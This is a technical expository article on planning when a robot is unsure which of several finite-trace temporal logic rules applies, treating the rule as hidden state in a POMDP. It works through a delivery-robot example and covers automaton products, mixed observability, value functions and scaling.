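# Treating an unknown temporal specification as hidden state in a POMDP

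## What does it mean to make the rule part of the hidden state?

A temporal specification is a requirement on a whole sequence of events, such as "visit the desk before delivering" or "close every door you open". Most planning research gives the agent one such rule and looks for behaviour that satisfies it. The problem is harder when the agent knows that one of several candidate rules is the true one, but not which. One approach is to treat the identity of the true rule as a hidden fact about the world, and to plan with the existing mathematics for acting when some facts are hidden.

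Suppose a robot has a package to deliver. On the way it can stop at a desk, a detour that costs 0.05. Delivery ends the episode, and the robot then earns 1 if its run satisfied the true rule and 0 if it did not. There are three candidates:

- Rule A: deliver, but only after visiting the desk. (Perhaps someone there has to sign the package out.)
- Rule B: deliver and never visit the desk. (Perhaps the person at the desk must not see the package.)
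- Rule C: deliver.

A run that never delivers earns nothing under any of them. That leaves two runs worth considering, with these payoffs:

| | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the recipient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go via the desk | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

If the robot is unsure only whether the rule is A or C, it can take the detour, which satisfies both for a small penalty of 0.05. No run satisfies both A and B, so a robot unsure between those two has to either guess or find out which rule applies.

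### Rules on finite traces

To score a run, the robot first needs a record of the facts that matter. Two labels represent these facts here, $b$ for "the robot is at the desk" and $d$ for "the package is delivered". A labelling function maps each step of the run to the set of labels that hold at that step, and the resulting sequence of sets is the trace. A short direct run might produce the trace $\emptyset, \emptyset, \{d\}$, and a run via the desk might produce $\emptyset, \{b\}, \emptyset, \{d\}$.

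Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on traces. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, which may run for ever, so its standard meaning assumes infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the version for runs that end, LTLf. It keeps the syntax and changes what the formulas mean. Number the steps of a trace from 0 to $last$. Then, at step $i$:

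- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at some step from $i$ to $last$.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $last$.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") holds if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ with $i \le j \le last$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The three candidate rules are then

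$$A:\ (\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ b) \wedge \mathsf{F}d \qquad B:\ \mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b \qquad C:\ \mathsf{F}d$$

The second half of rule A is necessary because a robot that visits the desk and then wanders off with the package still satisfies $\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ b$.

Because delivery ends the episode, the last step settles whether the robot has obeyed rule B, "never visit the desk". No finite part of an infinite run could confirm that it had. Some formulas also mean something different on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually $\varphi$" requires $\varphi$ to recur forever on an infinite trace, but only to hold at the last step of a finite one. Definitions of "until" also differ between papers, so a formula copied from one to another can change meaning slightly. Some robotics papers require $\psi$ to come true strictly later than step $i$, and under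 that definition a robot that starts at the desk, leaves and delivers would violate rule A.

### Why a temporal rule needs memory

The usual model for sequential decisions with random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s, a, s')$ for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the transition probabilities and rewards don't depend on how the agent reached that state.

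Temporal rules break this assumption about rewards. Suppose the robot is at the recipient's door with the package, having stopped at the desk in one history but not in another. Its position, the package and the next action are the same in both, yet under rule A the delivery earns 1 in one history and 0 in the other. No function $r(s, a, s')$ can return both numbers, so the reward becomes a function of the entire history of states and actions. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give the example of a robot that should provide coffee only after someone has requested it.

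The remedy is to carry forward the part of the history that matters and drop the rest, which is the job of an automaton. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that takes the current automaton state and the current set of labels to the next automaton state, and a subset of accepting states. It reads the trace one step at a time and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a standard result that *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) states compactly. (The reverse fails: De Giacomo and Vardi note that an automaton can check whether a trace has even length, and no LTLf formula can.)

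For rule A four states suffice. The automaton starts in "desk not yet visited". Reading $b$ moves it to "desk visited", and reading $d$ from there moves it to "satisfied". If it reads $d$ while the desk is still unvisited, it moves to "violated" and stays there. (The desk and the recipient are in different rooms, so $b$ and $d$ never hold together.)

Pairing the automaton state with the world state turns the two histories at the recipient's door into two different states, "at the door, desk visited" and "at the door, desk not visited", so the reward is again an ordinary function of the state. This works because, as *Do It for HER* (2026) explains, the automaton state captures the information about the history that the reward depends on. The reward machine in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) is a finite automaton that emits the rewards itself as it changes state.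 One of the paper's examples is a two-stage coffee delivery, with no reward for fetching the coffee and a reward for bringing it to the office. Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot base rewards on an unbounded count, such as how often the agent has visited a room.

### The rule as a hidden variable

So far we have assumed that the robot knows its rule. When it doesn't, the natural model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent does not see the state directly. The agent knows the probability distribution over initial states, and at each step it receives an observation whose probability depends on the current state.

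Since the agent cannot see the state, it works from a belief, a probability distribution over what is hidden. Here the hidden item is the true formula, so the belief assigns one number to each of A, B and C. (The letter $\beta$ stands for it below, since $b$ is the desk.) When evidence $o$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\beta'(\varphi) = \frac{P(o \mid \varphi, h)\,\beta(\varphi)}{\sum_{\psi} P(o \mid \psi, h)\,\beta(\psi)}$$

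where $h$ is everything the robot has seen and done so far, including its latest action. $P(o \mid \varphi, h)$ is the observation model, or likelihood: how probable this evidence would be if $\varphi$ were the true rule. Suppose the recipient calls out a remark that is twice as probable under A as under B. The odds of A against B then double, whatever they were before.

To make the rule part of the hidden state, we add a component $\varphi$ to the state, alongside the world state and the automaton's record of progress. The value of $\varphi$ is drawn from the robot's prior belief at the start, and no action changes it. The robot observes its position, the package and the desk, but never $\varphi$. Because the payoff depends on $\varphi$, it must also stay hidden while the robot acts. Otherwise the robot could infer the rule from its score. The delivery example meets this requirement automatically,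 because the payoff comes only with the delivery, when the robot has no decisions left to make.

The construction works the same way whether the hidden part of the state is a position, a medical diagnosis or a temporal logic formula, so one body of theory covers all three. This generality is the construction's appeal, but it also makes the literature confusing to read.

### Hidden world, uncertain labels, unknown rule

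In many papers that combine temporal rules with POMDPs, the formula is given and the world state is hidden. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), for example, takes one LTL formula and looks for a policy that satisfies it with high probability when the agent has only a belief about where it is. In the delivery example, this robot has been given rule A but cannot tell whether it has reached the desk because the building is dark. A better sensor would resolve its uncertainty about its location but add no information about its task.

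*Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) studies a closely related problem. The agent pursues an LTLf task and also tries to determine from partial observations whether its own trajectory complies with a given temporal property. It is inferring what happened, not which formula applies, because the formula is fixed.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where the labels are uncertain. It uses the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot sees its grid position perfectly but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell it puts the probability of gold at 0.6, so if it rounds its guesses to yes or no, it will record "gold collected" and set off for the depot with pyrite. The equivalent robot in the delivery example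 knows its position and knows that rule A applies, but is unsure whether the counter next to it is the desk that the rule means.

When the rule is unknown, the robot knows where it is and that this is the desk, but not whether stopping there fulfils or breaks its instructions. Treating the formula as hidden state is meant to solve only this problem.

When the world or the labels are uncertain, there is one automaton, and the agent is unsure which state that automaton is in. Li and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states pair the world state with the state of the reward machine. When only the rule is uncertain, the robot knows its trace exactly, so it can run the automata for A, B and C side by side. It doesn't know which of the three will be used to judge the trace.

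The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Lasting uncertainty about which counter is "the desk" could be rewritten as uncertainty between two formulas, one for each counter. This follows from the definitions, but it lengthens the list of candidate formulas and wouldn't suit the mining robot, which is uncertain about many separate cells.

Some systems face several of these gaps at once. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes an agent that holds beliefs about which propositions are true while estimating an unknown reward machine from its rewards. Inferring machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long in that implementation. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a robot with a camera jointly resolves the state of its surroundings, which states would count as success, and which actions are feasible.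 The paper calls maintaining that belief exactly intractable and uses an approximation. Real robots probably face the combined problem, but it is easier to understand what a hidden rule adds when everything else is held fixed, so the delivery robot sees its world and its labels perfectly.

### What an agent can do about an unknown rule

The approach that takes the least computation is to commit to the most likely formula and plan as if it were certain. This needs only one automaton and no belief after the first step, but it discards information that would have been easy to use. Suppose rule C is the most likely, A is close behind, and B is a remote possibility. The committed robot goes straight to the recipient, because under C visiting the desk would waste 0.05. It then fails whenever A is true, even though the detour to the desk would have satisfied both A and C.

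Alternatively, the agent can keep all the candidates with their probabilities, plan once for the behaviour that does best on average, and never revise the probabilities while it acts. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) developed this approach for LTL formulas. It handles the case just described, because the detour does best on average. It helps much less when A and B are the most probable candidates.

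The remaining response is to treat the formula as hidden state and keep learning about it. The robot revises its belief as evidence arrives, and its plan accounts for future evidence. Asking the recipient a question, or waiting to see whether other couriers stop at the desk, becomes an ordinary action that takes time now but may lead to a better choice later. If no informative evidence can reach the robot before it delivers, its belief doesn't change and the plan is the same as with a fixed distribution.

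*MIGU* (2026), a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions about objects, is a simple example of the choice between committing to an interpretation and learning more. The robot has several hypotheses about what an instruction refers to and keeps the smallest set that covers at least 90% of its belief. It then either executes the top hypothesis or asks a yes-or-no question about an attribute such as colour or position. This choice is a POMDP with one-step lookahead, in which the value of executing is the probability of the top hypothesis times the reward for success.

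That formula needs to change for temporal rules because it assumes that acting on the wrong hypothesis earns nothing. This is reasonable if the robot picks up the wrong cup, but temporal rules overlap. A robot that goes via the desk to satisfy rule A also earns the reward if C is the true rule, so the value of a run depends on the combined probability of all the rules it satisfies. This is an inference from the semantics, not a result in *MIGU*. It implies that a method built for mutually exclusive hypotheses will tend to undervalue acting when the candidates are formulas.

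*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the hidden-specification model to language-model assistants. The task description is ordinary and contains no temporal formula, but the structure matches closely. The state contains a true specification that stays fixed for the whole conversation, the assistant sees only the dialogue, and at each turn it either asks something or commits to executing the task. To measure what the assistant believes, Dai and colleagues have it rank 15 candidates, the true specification and 14 variations on it, after every turn. They do this in a separate thread so that the list does not leak into the conversation.

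Starting from vague requests, the 14 models tested ranked the true task first in an average of 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional work tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Blind guessing would give about 7%. The shopping result is the most informative because the same models score between 81% and 88% when the shopping task is fully specified, so they can do the task once they know what it is. Part of the problem was committing too early, as GPT-5.4 did after one or two turns on average in every domain. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may understate what they can do. People in the same setting reached 48%. Dai and colleagues report that this beat every model, but a few models scored higher in single domains (Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61% on the command-line tasks), so the comparison presumably uses an average or a shared subset.

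These numbers show that committing too early is a common failure, but not that solving a POMDP would fix it, because the models were not solving one. Dai and colleagues use the POMDP to describe and score the interaction.

Like every hidden-rule model, theirs assumes that there is a fixed truth to find. They motivate the work by observing that users arrive with incomplete and even inconsistent goals, but then model the user as having one complete specification from the start, with a separate "intent state" for how much of it the user has revealed so far. The assumption is harmless when an office has already settled its delivery rule, but it is false when a person hasn't yet decided whether the desk matters. The belief would then be tracking something that does not exist yet.

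### Where the idea comes from

Researchers modeled goals as hidden state in POMDPs before they did the same with formulas. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed that a computer assistant should treat its user's unobserved goal as the hidden state. Woodward and Wood, in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), did the same for a robot learning a new task from a human teacher, with the task details as hidden variables that never change and the teacher's signals as observations. They preferred this to trial and error because a robot that keeps performing the whole task as it currently understands it is probably not learning the task in the quickest way. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), as in the delivery example, the environment is fully known and only the user's goal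 is uncertain.

A parallel line of work models the human as a player with their own policy, as in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where only the human observes the reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces what are now called assistance games to both that paper and the hidden-goal models of Fern and colleagues. In all of these, a goal or a set of reward parameters is hidden. Beliefs over LTL formulas came from research on inferring rules from demonstrations, and were first used for planning in the 2019 work on uncertain specifications, which holds the belief fixed during execution.

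Little published work both treats a temporal formula as the hidden state and plans in anticipation of learning about it within the same run. The most closely related paper is *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020). Its robot does not know the true LTL formula, so it keeps a belief over candidates and updates that belief from demonstrations and from a teacher's verdicts on its own attempts. When a teacher is present, the robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain under its current belief, because the verdict on that run should teach it the most. In a user study on setting a dinner table, the learned belief reached an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification.

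That robot learns between runs. The teacher judges a complete execution, the robot updates its belief, and the next execution starts afresh, so a bad attempt wastes only the time it took. The delivery robot has one package and one run, so it has to gather any evidence during the same run that decides its reward. For example, it can't test rule B by walking up to the desk without breaking that rule.

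## How is the planning problem built from formulas, automata and beliefs?

The delivery robot has to learn and act in the same run. As it moves, its position and its progress under each candidate rule change, and its belief about the true rule may change too, so the state of the planning model has to include all three. The simplest way to build the model is to start with one rule that the robot knows, add an automaton for every other candidate, and hide only which automaton represents the true rule.

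### The product for one known rule

Take an MDP with a labelling function $L$, and the automaton for one rule, with states $q$, transition function $\delta$ and accepting states $F$. Their product is a larger MDP whose states are the pairs $(s, q)$. When an action moves the world from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads the labels of $s'$ and moves as well:

$$p^{\times}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

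The labels determine the automaton's next state, so all the randomness comes from the world. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends with the automaton in an accepting state, and the probability of ending there is the probability of obeying the rule. As Li and colleagues note for reward machines, an optimal policy needs only the current world state and automaton state.

Papers differ on which labels the automaton reads. In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020), it reads the labels of the state the agent is leaving, while Shah and colleagues use the state the agent enters. On an infinite run, using the state the agent is leaving only delays the automaton by one step. In the delivery example this delay would be a bug, because the episode ends on delivery and the automaton would never read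 $d$.

### One automaton per candidate, and a hidden index

Now suppose there are $n$ candidates $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$. Candidate $j$ has its own automaton, with states $Q_j$, transition function $\delta_j$ and accepting states $F_j$, and all $n$ automata read the same trace side by side. One more component, an index $i$ between 1 and $n$, names the true formula. Writing $\mathbf{q}$ for the list $(q_1, \dots, q_n)$, the POMDP has:

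- states $(s, q_1, \dots, q_n, i)$;
- the same actions as the original MDP;
- transitions in which $s'$ follows $p(s' \mid s, a)$, each automaton moves to $q'_j = \delta_j(q_j, L(s'))$, and $i$ stays as it was;
- observations $(s', o)$, in which the robot sees the new world state exactly and receives evidence $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid i, s', \mathbf{q}', a)$;
- an initial belief that puts probability $\beta_0(i)$ on each index, with a known starting state whose labels the automata have already read;
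- a reward that depends on automaton $i$ alone:

$$R_i(s,\mathbf{q},a,s') = -c(s,a,s') + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the episode ends at } s' \text{ and } q'_i \in F_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the step, which is 0.05 for going to the desk and 0 otherwise. The likelihood $Z$ may depend on the current state but not on the rest of the history. If a remark became more likely the longer the robot had been in the building, the state would also have to include the elapsed time.

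Adding the cost to the payoff for obeying the rule fixes how much of one offsets the other. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) keeps them separate by maximising reward subject to a minimum probability of satisfying the formula. When the rule is hidden, the robot may be unable to reach that minimum, whatever cost it incurs. For example, if A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3, and no evidence arrives, no plan obeys the true rule with probability above 0.7.

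The tuple combines several published constructions. Shah and colleagues run one automaton per candidate in parallel, but they average the reward over a fixed belief and so need no hidden index. The index comes from work on hidden environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) turns a multi-environment MDP, in which one of several known environments is real, into a POMDP by giving each environment its own copy of the state space. The policy observes the state but not which copy it is in. The closest match is in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), where a single model simulates every environment within its state, and the true environment determines which simulated copy produces the observations and rewards. Replacing the simulated environments with automata gives the model above, but this step is an inference, since both papers are about hidden environments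 rather than hidden formulas.

Both papers also have a different objective. They look for policies that work in whichever environment is the real one, whereas the delivery robot maximises its average payoff under a prior. If the robot were unsure between A and B and maximised its worst-case payoff instead, it would choose between the two runs by tossing a fair coin. Its expected payoff would then be 0.475 under either rule, and no other mixture guarantees as much.

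### What stays hidden when the labels are visible

If the robot sees its labels, it can compute every $q_j$. For a single rule, *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (2023) states that an agent can work out the automaton's past states if it receives the labels and knows the automaton, but not if it doesn't know its task. The delivery robot doesn't know its task, but it knows every candidate's automaton, so only the index remains hidden.

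The general name for such a model is a mixed observability MDP (MOMDP). *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, splits the state into a part $x$ that the agent sees and a part $y$ that it doesn't, and keeps a belief over $y$ only. In its example, an underwater vehicle has 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, so a belief over the full state has 12,500 entries. If instruments report depth and orientation exactly, the planner can work with 125 separate belief spaces of 100 entries each.

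For the hidden rule, $x$ is $(s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$ and $y$ is $i$. The belief is a list of $n$ probabilities, no matter how large the building is or how complicated the formulas are. *Learning to Trust* (2025) observes that the split saves most when the visible part is large compared with the hidden part. Hidden formulas fit this well because the visible part includes the states of all the automata, while the hidden part has only $n$ values.

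Earlier papers describe both the split and its use for uncertain objectives. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) lists uncertain rewards as one thing a MOMDP can represent. *Time-Optimal Navigation in Uncertain Environments with High-Level Specifications* (2021) uses the same split for a known specification in a partly hidden environment.

The hidden-rule model is simpler than a general MOMDP in that the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ are the same whichever formula is true. An agent in a multi-environment MDP can learn which environment it is in by watching what its actions do, because the environments differ in their transitions, whereas the delivery robot has to learn everything about the rule from $o$. If other couriers use the same building and their routes depend on the rule, the modeller has to include their movements in $o$ for the robot to learn from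 them.

### The equation to solve

The planning problem now has a state that the robot knows completely: the world state, the automaton states and its own belief. This is the belief-augmented product. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, and here it reads

$$V(s,\mathbf{q},\beta)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\sum_{i}\beta(i)\,R_i(s,\mathbf{q},a,s')+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid\beta)\,V(s',\mathbf{q}',\beta^{o})\Big]$$

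with $V = 0$ once the episode is over. The belief $\beta^{o}$ comes from Bayes' rule with $Z$ as the likelihood, and two other quantities follow from the model:

$$q'_j=\delta_j(q_j,L(s')),\qquad P(o\mid\beta)=\sum_i\beta(i)\,Z(o\mid i,s',\mathbf{q}',a)$$

For each action, the robot averages over the possible next world states, and then over the evidence it might receive in each. The inner sum over $i$ is the expected reward for the step, with the reward under each candidate specification weighted by that candidate's current probability. The last term accounts for future learning by valuing each future state at the belief the robot would hold after receiving the evidence. *FHHOP* (Zhang and Chen, 2012) gives the belief update and value function for MOMDPs in general. The equation above is the special case in which the hidden part of the state never changes and the visible part includes automata.

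To solve the delivery example for A and B by hand, we need both automata. Rule A's has the four states described earlier. The one for B has three. It starts in "open", moves to "satisfied" if it reads $d$ and to "violated" if it reads $b$. Three times four is twelve combinations, but the robot can reach only these:

| What the robot has done | Automaton for A | Automaton for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | desk not yet visited | open |
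| Visited the desk | desk visited | violated |
| Delivered directly | violated | satisfied |
| Delivered via the desk | satisfied | violated |

The last two end the episode. (If it continued after delivery, a robot that had delivered directly could still wander over to the desk and violate both rules, which would make a fifth combination.)

Suppose A has probability 0.7 and no evidence is available. The robot's options can be valued backwards, starting from the desk. A robot that has visited the desk can only deliver, which gives a reward of 1 if A is the true rule, so its expected reward from there is 0.7. Going to the desk subtracts 0.05, so that route is worth 0.65 from the start. Delivering directly gives a reward of 1 only if B is the true rule, so it is worth 0.30, and the robot goes to the desk first.

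### Plans as vectors

This calculation gives the answer for one belief. To get the answer for every belief, we can evaluate each plan once under each rule and average later. The columns for A and B in the delivery example's payoff table already contain these values, which form the vectors $(0.95, -0.05)$ for "desk, then deliver" and $(0, 1)$ for "deliver directly". In general, entry $i$ of a plan's vector is the probability that the plan satisfies $\varphi_i$, minus the plan's expected cost.

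If $p$ is the probability of A, the detour has expected value $0.95p - 0.05(1-p) = p - 0.05$ and direct delivery has expected value $1 - p$. These are equal at $p = 0.525$, so the robot should stop at the desk when $p$ is above that and go straight to the recipient when it is below. The threshold is slightly above one half because the detour lowers the value by 0.05.

Each plan's value is a straight line in $p$, and the robot takes whichever line is higher. The value function is therefore V-shaped, equal to 1 at $p = 0$, falling to 0.475 at $p = 0.525$ and rising to 0.95 at $p = 1$. A function made by taking the highest of several straight lines is piecewise linear and convex, which means that it bends only upwards. (The low point of 0.475 matches the guarantee of the coin-tossing robot. This isn't a coincidence, because $p = 0.525$ is the prior that an adversary would choose.)

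The argument still works when plans react to evidence. Suppose the robot can wait for a remark that it hears with probability 2/3 if A is true and 1/3 if B is true. It could then go via the desk if it hears the remark and deliver directly if it doesn't. Under A this plan earns $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) \approx 0.633$, and under B it earns $\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.05) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) = 0.65$. The plan branches, but its vector is still two numbers, $(0.633, 0.65)$, so its value is still a straight line in $p$. That line is the highest of the three when $p$ is between about 0.36 and 0.69. At $p = 0.7$ the robot should go via the desk whatever it hears, because silence would only lower the probability of A to about 0.54, which is still above the threshold.

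All of this is standard POMDP theory applied to formulas. *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for POMDPs* (2013) credits Sondik with the result that the value function is piecewise linear and convex when the number of steps is limited. It describes each of the vectors that define this function, called $\alpha$-vectors, as the value of a conditional plan. Zhang and Chen note that such a function can still approximate the true value arbitrarily closely when the number of steps is unlimited.

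Ong and colleagues explain that a MOMDP has a separate set of vectors for each value of the visible part of the state. At the start of the delivery example, with no evidence available, the set contains two vectors, one for the detour and one for direct delivery. Once the robot has visited the desk, the set contains only $(1, 0)$, because the robot has already made the detour and B can no longer be satisfied.

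The drawback is the number of plans. *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2014) reports that the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of steps. The planner can discard any vector that is never the best, but according to the paper, finding those vectors also takes a lot of computation.

Convexity also depends on what the automata read. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write a similar Bellman equation over a belief and an automaton state. Their single, known formula constrains the belief itself, for example by requiring that the agent's estimated probability of being somewhere unsafe eventually stay below 0.1. They state that the maximum probability of satisfying the formula is convex and piecewise linear in the belief. This seems doubtful, because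 if a formula requires the estimate to be below 0.1 now, the probability of satisfying it jumps from 1 to 0 as the estimate crosses 0.1, and a convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain. The delivery model avoids this problem because its automata read events, and changing the robot's belief does not change whether it has been to the desk.

### When the labels are hidden too

Suppose the building is dark, and the robot is only 80% sure that it has found the desk. It then no longer knows which states the automata are in. Bouton and colleagues handle this for a single known formula by including the automaton state in the belief alongside the world state. The reward for a step then has to be an average. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines this average for one known reward machine by summing the rewards for the possible machine states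 and labels, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the candidate specifications are A and B, and delivering now satisfies A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If A still has probability 0.7, the expected reward is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, before subtracting the penalty for the detour.

The belief has to assign a probability to each combination of the rule and whether the robot has found the desk, because tracking the two separately fails as soon as some evidence bears on both. Suppose a clerk at the desk always protests if the rule is B, and nobody protests otherwise. If the robot hears no protest, it can rule out "at the desk, and B is true", which had probability 0.24. The probability of "at the desk, and A is true" then rises from 0.56 to about 0.74. The separate probabilities are now about 0.74 for the desk and 0.92 for A, and multiplying them gives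 0.68, which is too low.

The reward depends only on the true formula's automaton. If the evidence doesn't depend on the other automata either, the hidden state can leave them out and be $(s, q_i, i)$. For A and B, this gives $4 + 3 = 7$ hidden possibilities at each world state, compared with $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ for the full list $(q_A, q_B, i)$, because the automata's sizes are added instead of multiplied. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* uses this side-by-side arrangement, but applying it to formulas is again an inference.

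The same trick doesn't help when the labels are visible. For each candidate, the belief would then place all the weight on one automaton state, and the planner would have to distinguish all combinations of those states, which are the lists $(q_1, \dots, q_n)$ again.

Another way to handle uncertain labels is to move the uncertainty into the transitions. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) uses one known formula and gives each edge of the product the total probability of the labels that would move the automaton along it. The automaton state becomes visible again if the robot learns the true label on arrival, but a robot that never learns it needs the larger belief.

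*REBA* (2026) addresses a further difficulty with hidden labels, which is that a belief varies continuously, while an automaton has finite memory and changes state in response to definite labels. The system identifies beliefs that are reliable enough to support symbolic reasoning and builds a finite automaton from them. A robot that observes its labels doesn't need this step, even if its rule is unknown, because its automata don't take beliefs as input.

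### How large the product gets

In the worst case, the joint automaton has $|Q_1| \times \dots \times |Q_n|$ states, which is exponential in the number of candidates. The individual automata can also be large. According to *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020), translating an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the worst case, but some fairly expressive fragments of LTL translate in polynomial time.

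When the candidate formulas resemble each other, far fewer combinations of automaton states can occur than in the worst case. In an example from Shah and colleagues, two formulas have automata with four and three states, but only five of the twelve combinations can occur. They find these five by starting from the initial combination and expanding outwards.

The dinner-table experiment is a better test. The automaton for the most likely formula alone had 193 states. The joint automaton had 353 states for three formulas, 449 for four and 3,025 for all 25. Three unrelated automata of about 193 states each would have had a product of around seven million states. The 25 formulas were inferred from the same set of demonstrations, so their requirements largely overlapped. The joint automaton would probably grow much faster if the candidate formulas described unrelated tasks.

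Combining the joint automaton's 3,025 states with the 256 states of the table gave 774,400 states, one for every pairing. Many of these pairings presumably can't occur, because much of an automaton's progress depends on which objects the robot has placed, and the state of the table already shows that.

Shared subformulas also explain most of the saving in the delivery example. All three rules contain $\mathsf{F}d$, so the planner needs only one record of whether the robot has delivered. Adding C, whose automaton has two states, raises the worst case from 12 to 24 but adds no combinations to the four in the table above. Those four record whether the robot has visited the desk and whether it has delivered.

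Minimisation goes further. With a single formula, it merges two states if every continuation leads to the same verdict from both. With several candidate formulas, the verdicts must match for each candidate. If the planner compared only a combined verdict, such as whether the run satisfied at least one candidate, it would merge "delivered directly" with "delivered via the desk", and the merged state would no longer show which rule the robot had obeyed.

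The planner can also stop running the automaton of a candidate whose verdict can't change any more. After the robot visits the desk, B is permanently violated, and the planner needs to store only that fact. It must still keep B in the belief, because breaking a rule is not evidence that the rule was false. A planner that dropped B after the desk visit and rescaled the remaining probabilities would value the position at 1 instead of 0.7, and would then choose the detour at the start even if A were very unlikely. The planner can remove a candidate from both the automata and the belief only when evidence rules that candidate out.

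### Runs that never end

Everything so far relies on the episode having a last step, when the reward can depend on whether automaton $i$ accepts. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* describes the finite-trace case as a one-shot reachability problem, in which the agent only has to reach a certain set of states once.

On an infinite run, there may be no step at which to give the reward of 1, because a finite part of the run may not be enough to determine whether the whole run satisfies the rule. For example, if the rule is "always eventually visit the desk", a robot that has visited the desk a thousand times might never return, and one that has stayed away for a thousand steps might still go back. The automaton therefore needs an acceptance condition that covers the whole infinite run. Bouton and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which accepts a run if it visits certain states infinitely often and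 certain others only finitely often.

Rules that contain "never" are an intermediate case. Shah and colleagues count a formula as satisfied once only a prohibition remains. Under Rule B, the robot would therefore receive the reward on delivery, when all it still has to do is stay away from the desk. That is correct if the episode ends there, but wrong if the robot continues and passes the desk on its way home.

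For general LTL formulas, Bouton and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when it enters a set of states where it can remain forever while meeting the acceptance condition. They state that the optimal value is then the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. But they identify these sets as if the agent could see the state. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* gives a counterexample with two states that look the same to the agent, where an action required in one is fatal in the other. Each state counts as a success by itself, but no policy that treats them alike is certain to succeed in both.

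This problem can arise even when the rule is the only thing hidden from the robot. Suppose one candidate is "always eventually visit the desk" and the other is "from some point on, never visit the desk". If the robot knew the rule, it could satisfy either one for certain from anywhere in the building, so every state would count as a success and the planner would report a value of 1 at the start. But every infinite run satisfies exactly one of the two rules, so if the first has probability 0.7 and no evidence arrives, the true value is 0.7.

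*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* avoids such overestimates by counting only the part of the belief on which a single policy is certain to succeed. In this example, this would presumably give the correct 0.7. In general it gives only a lower bound because, the paper argues, computing the exact reward for full LTL in a POMDP is undecidable.

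## What can the agent do if nothing tells it the rule while it acts?

Suppose the delivery robot works in an empty building and has nobody to call. It gets no evidence about the rule before it delivers, so its belief stays the same throughout the run, and $\beta^o$ in the Bellman equation above always equals $\beta_0$. The planner can therefore drop the belief from the state, leaving an ordinary MDP over world states and automaton states.

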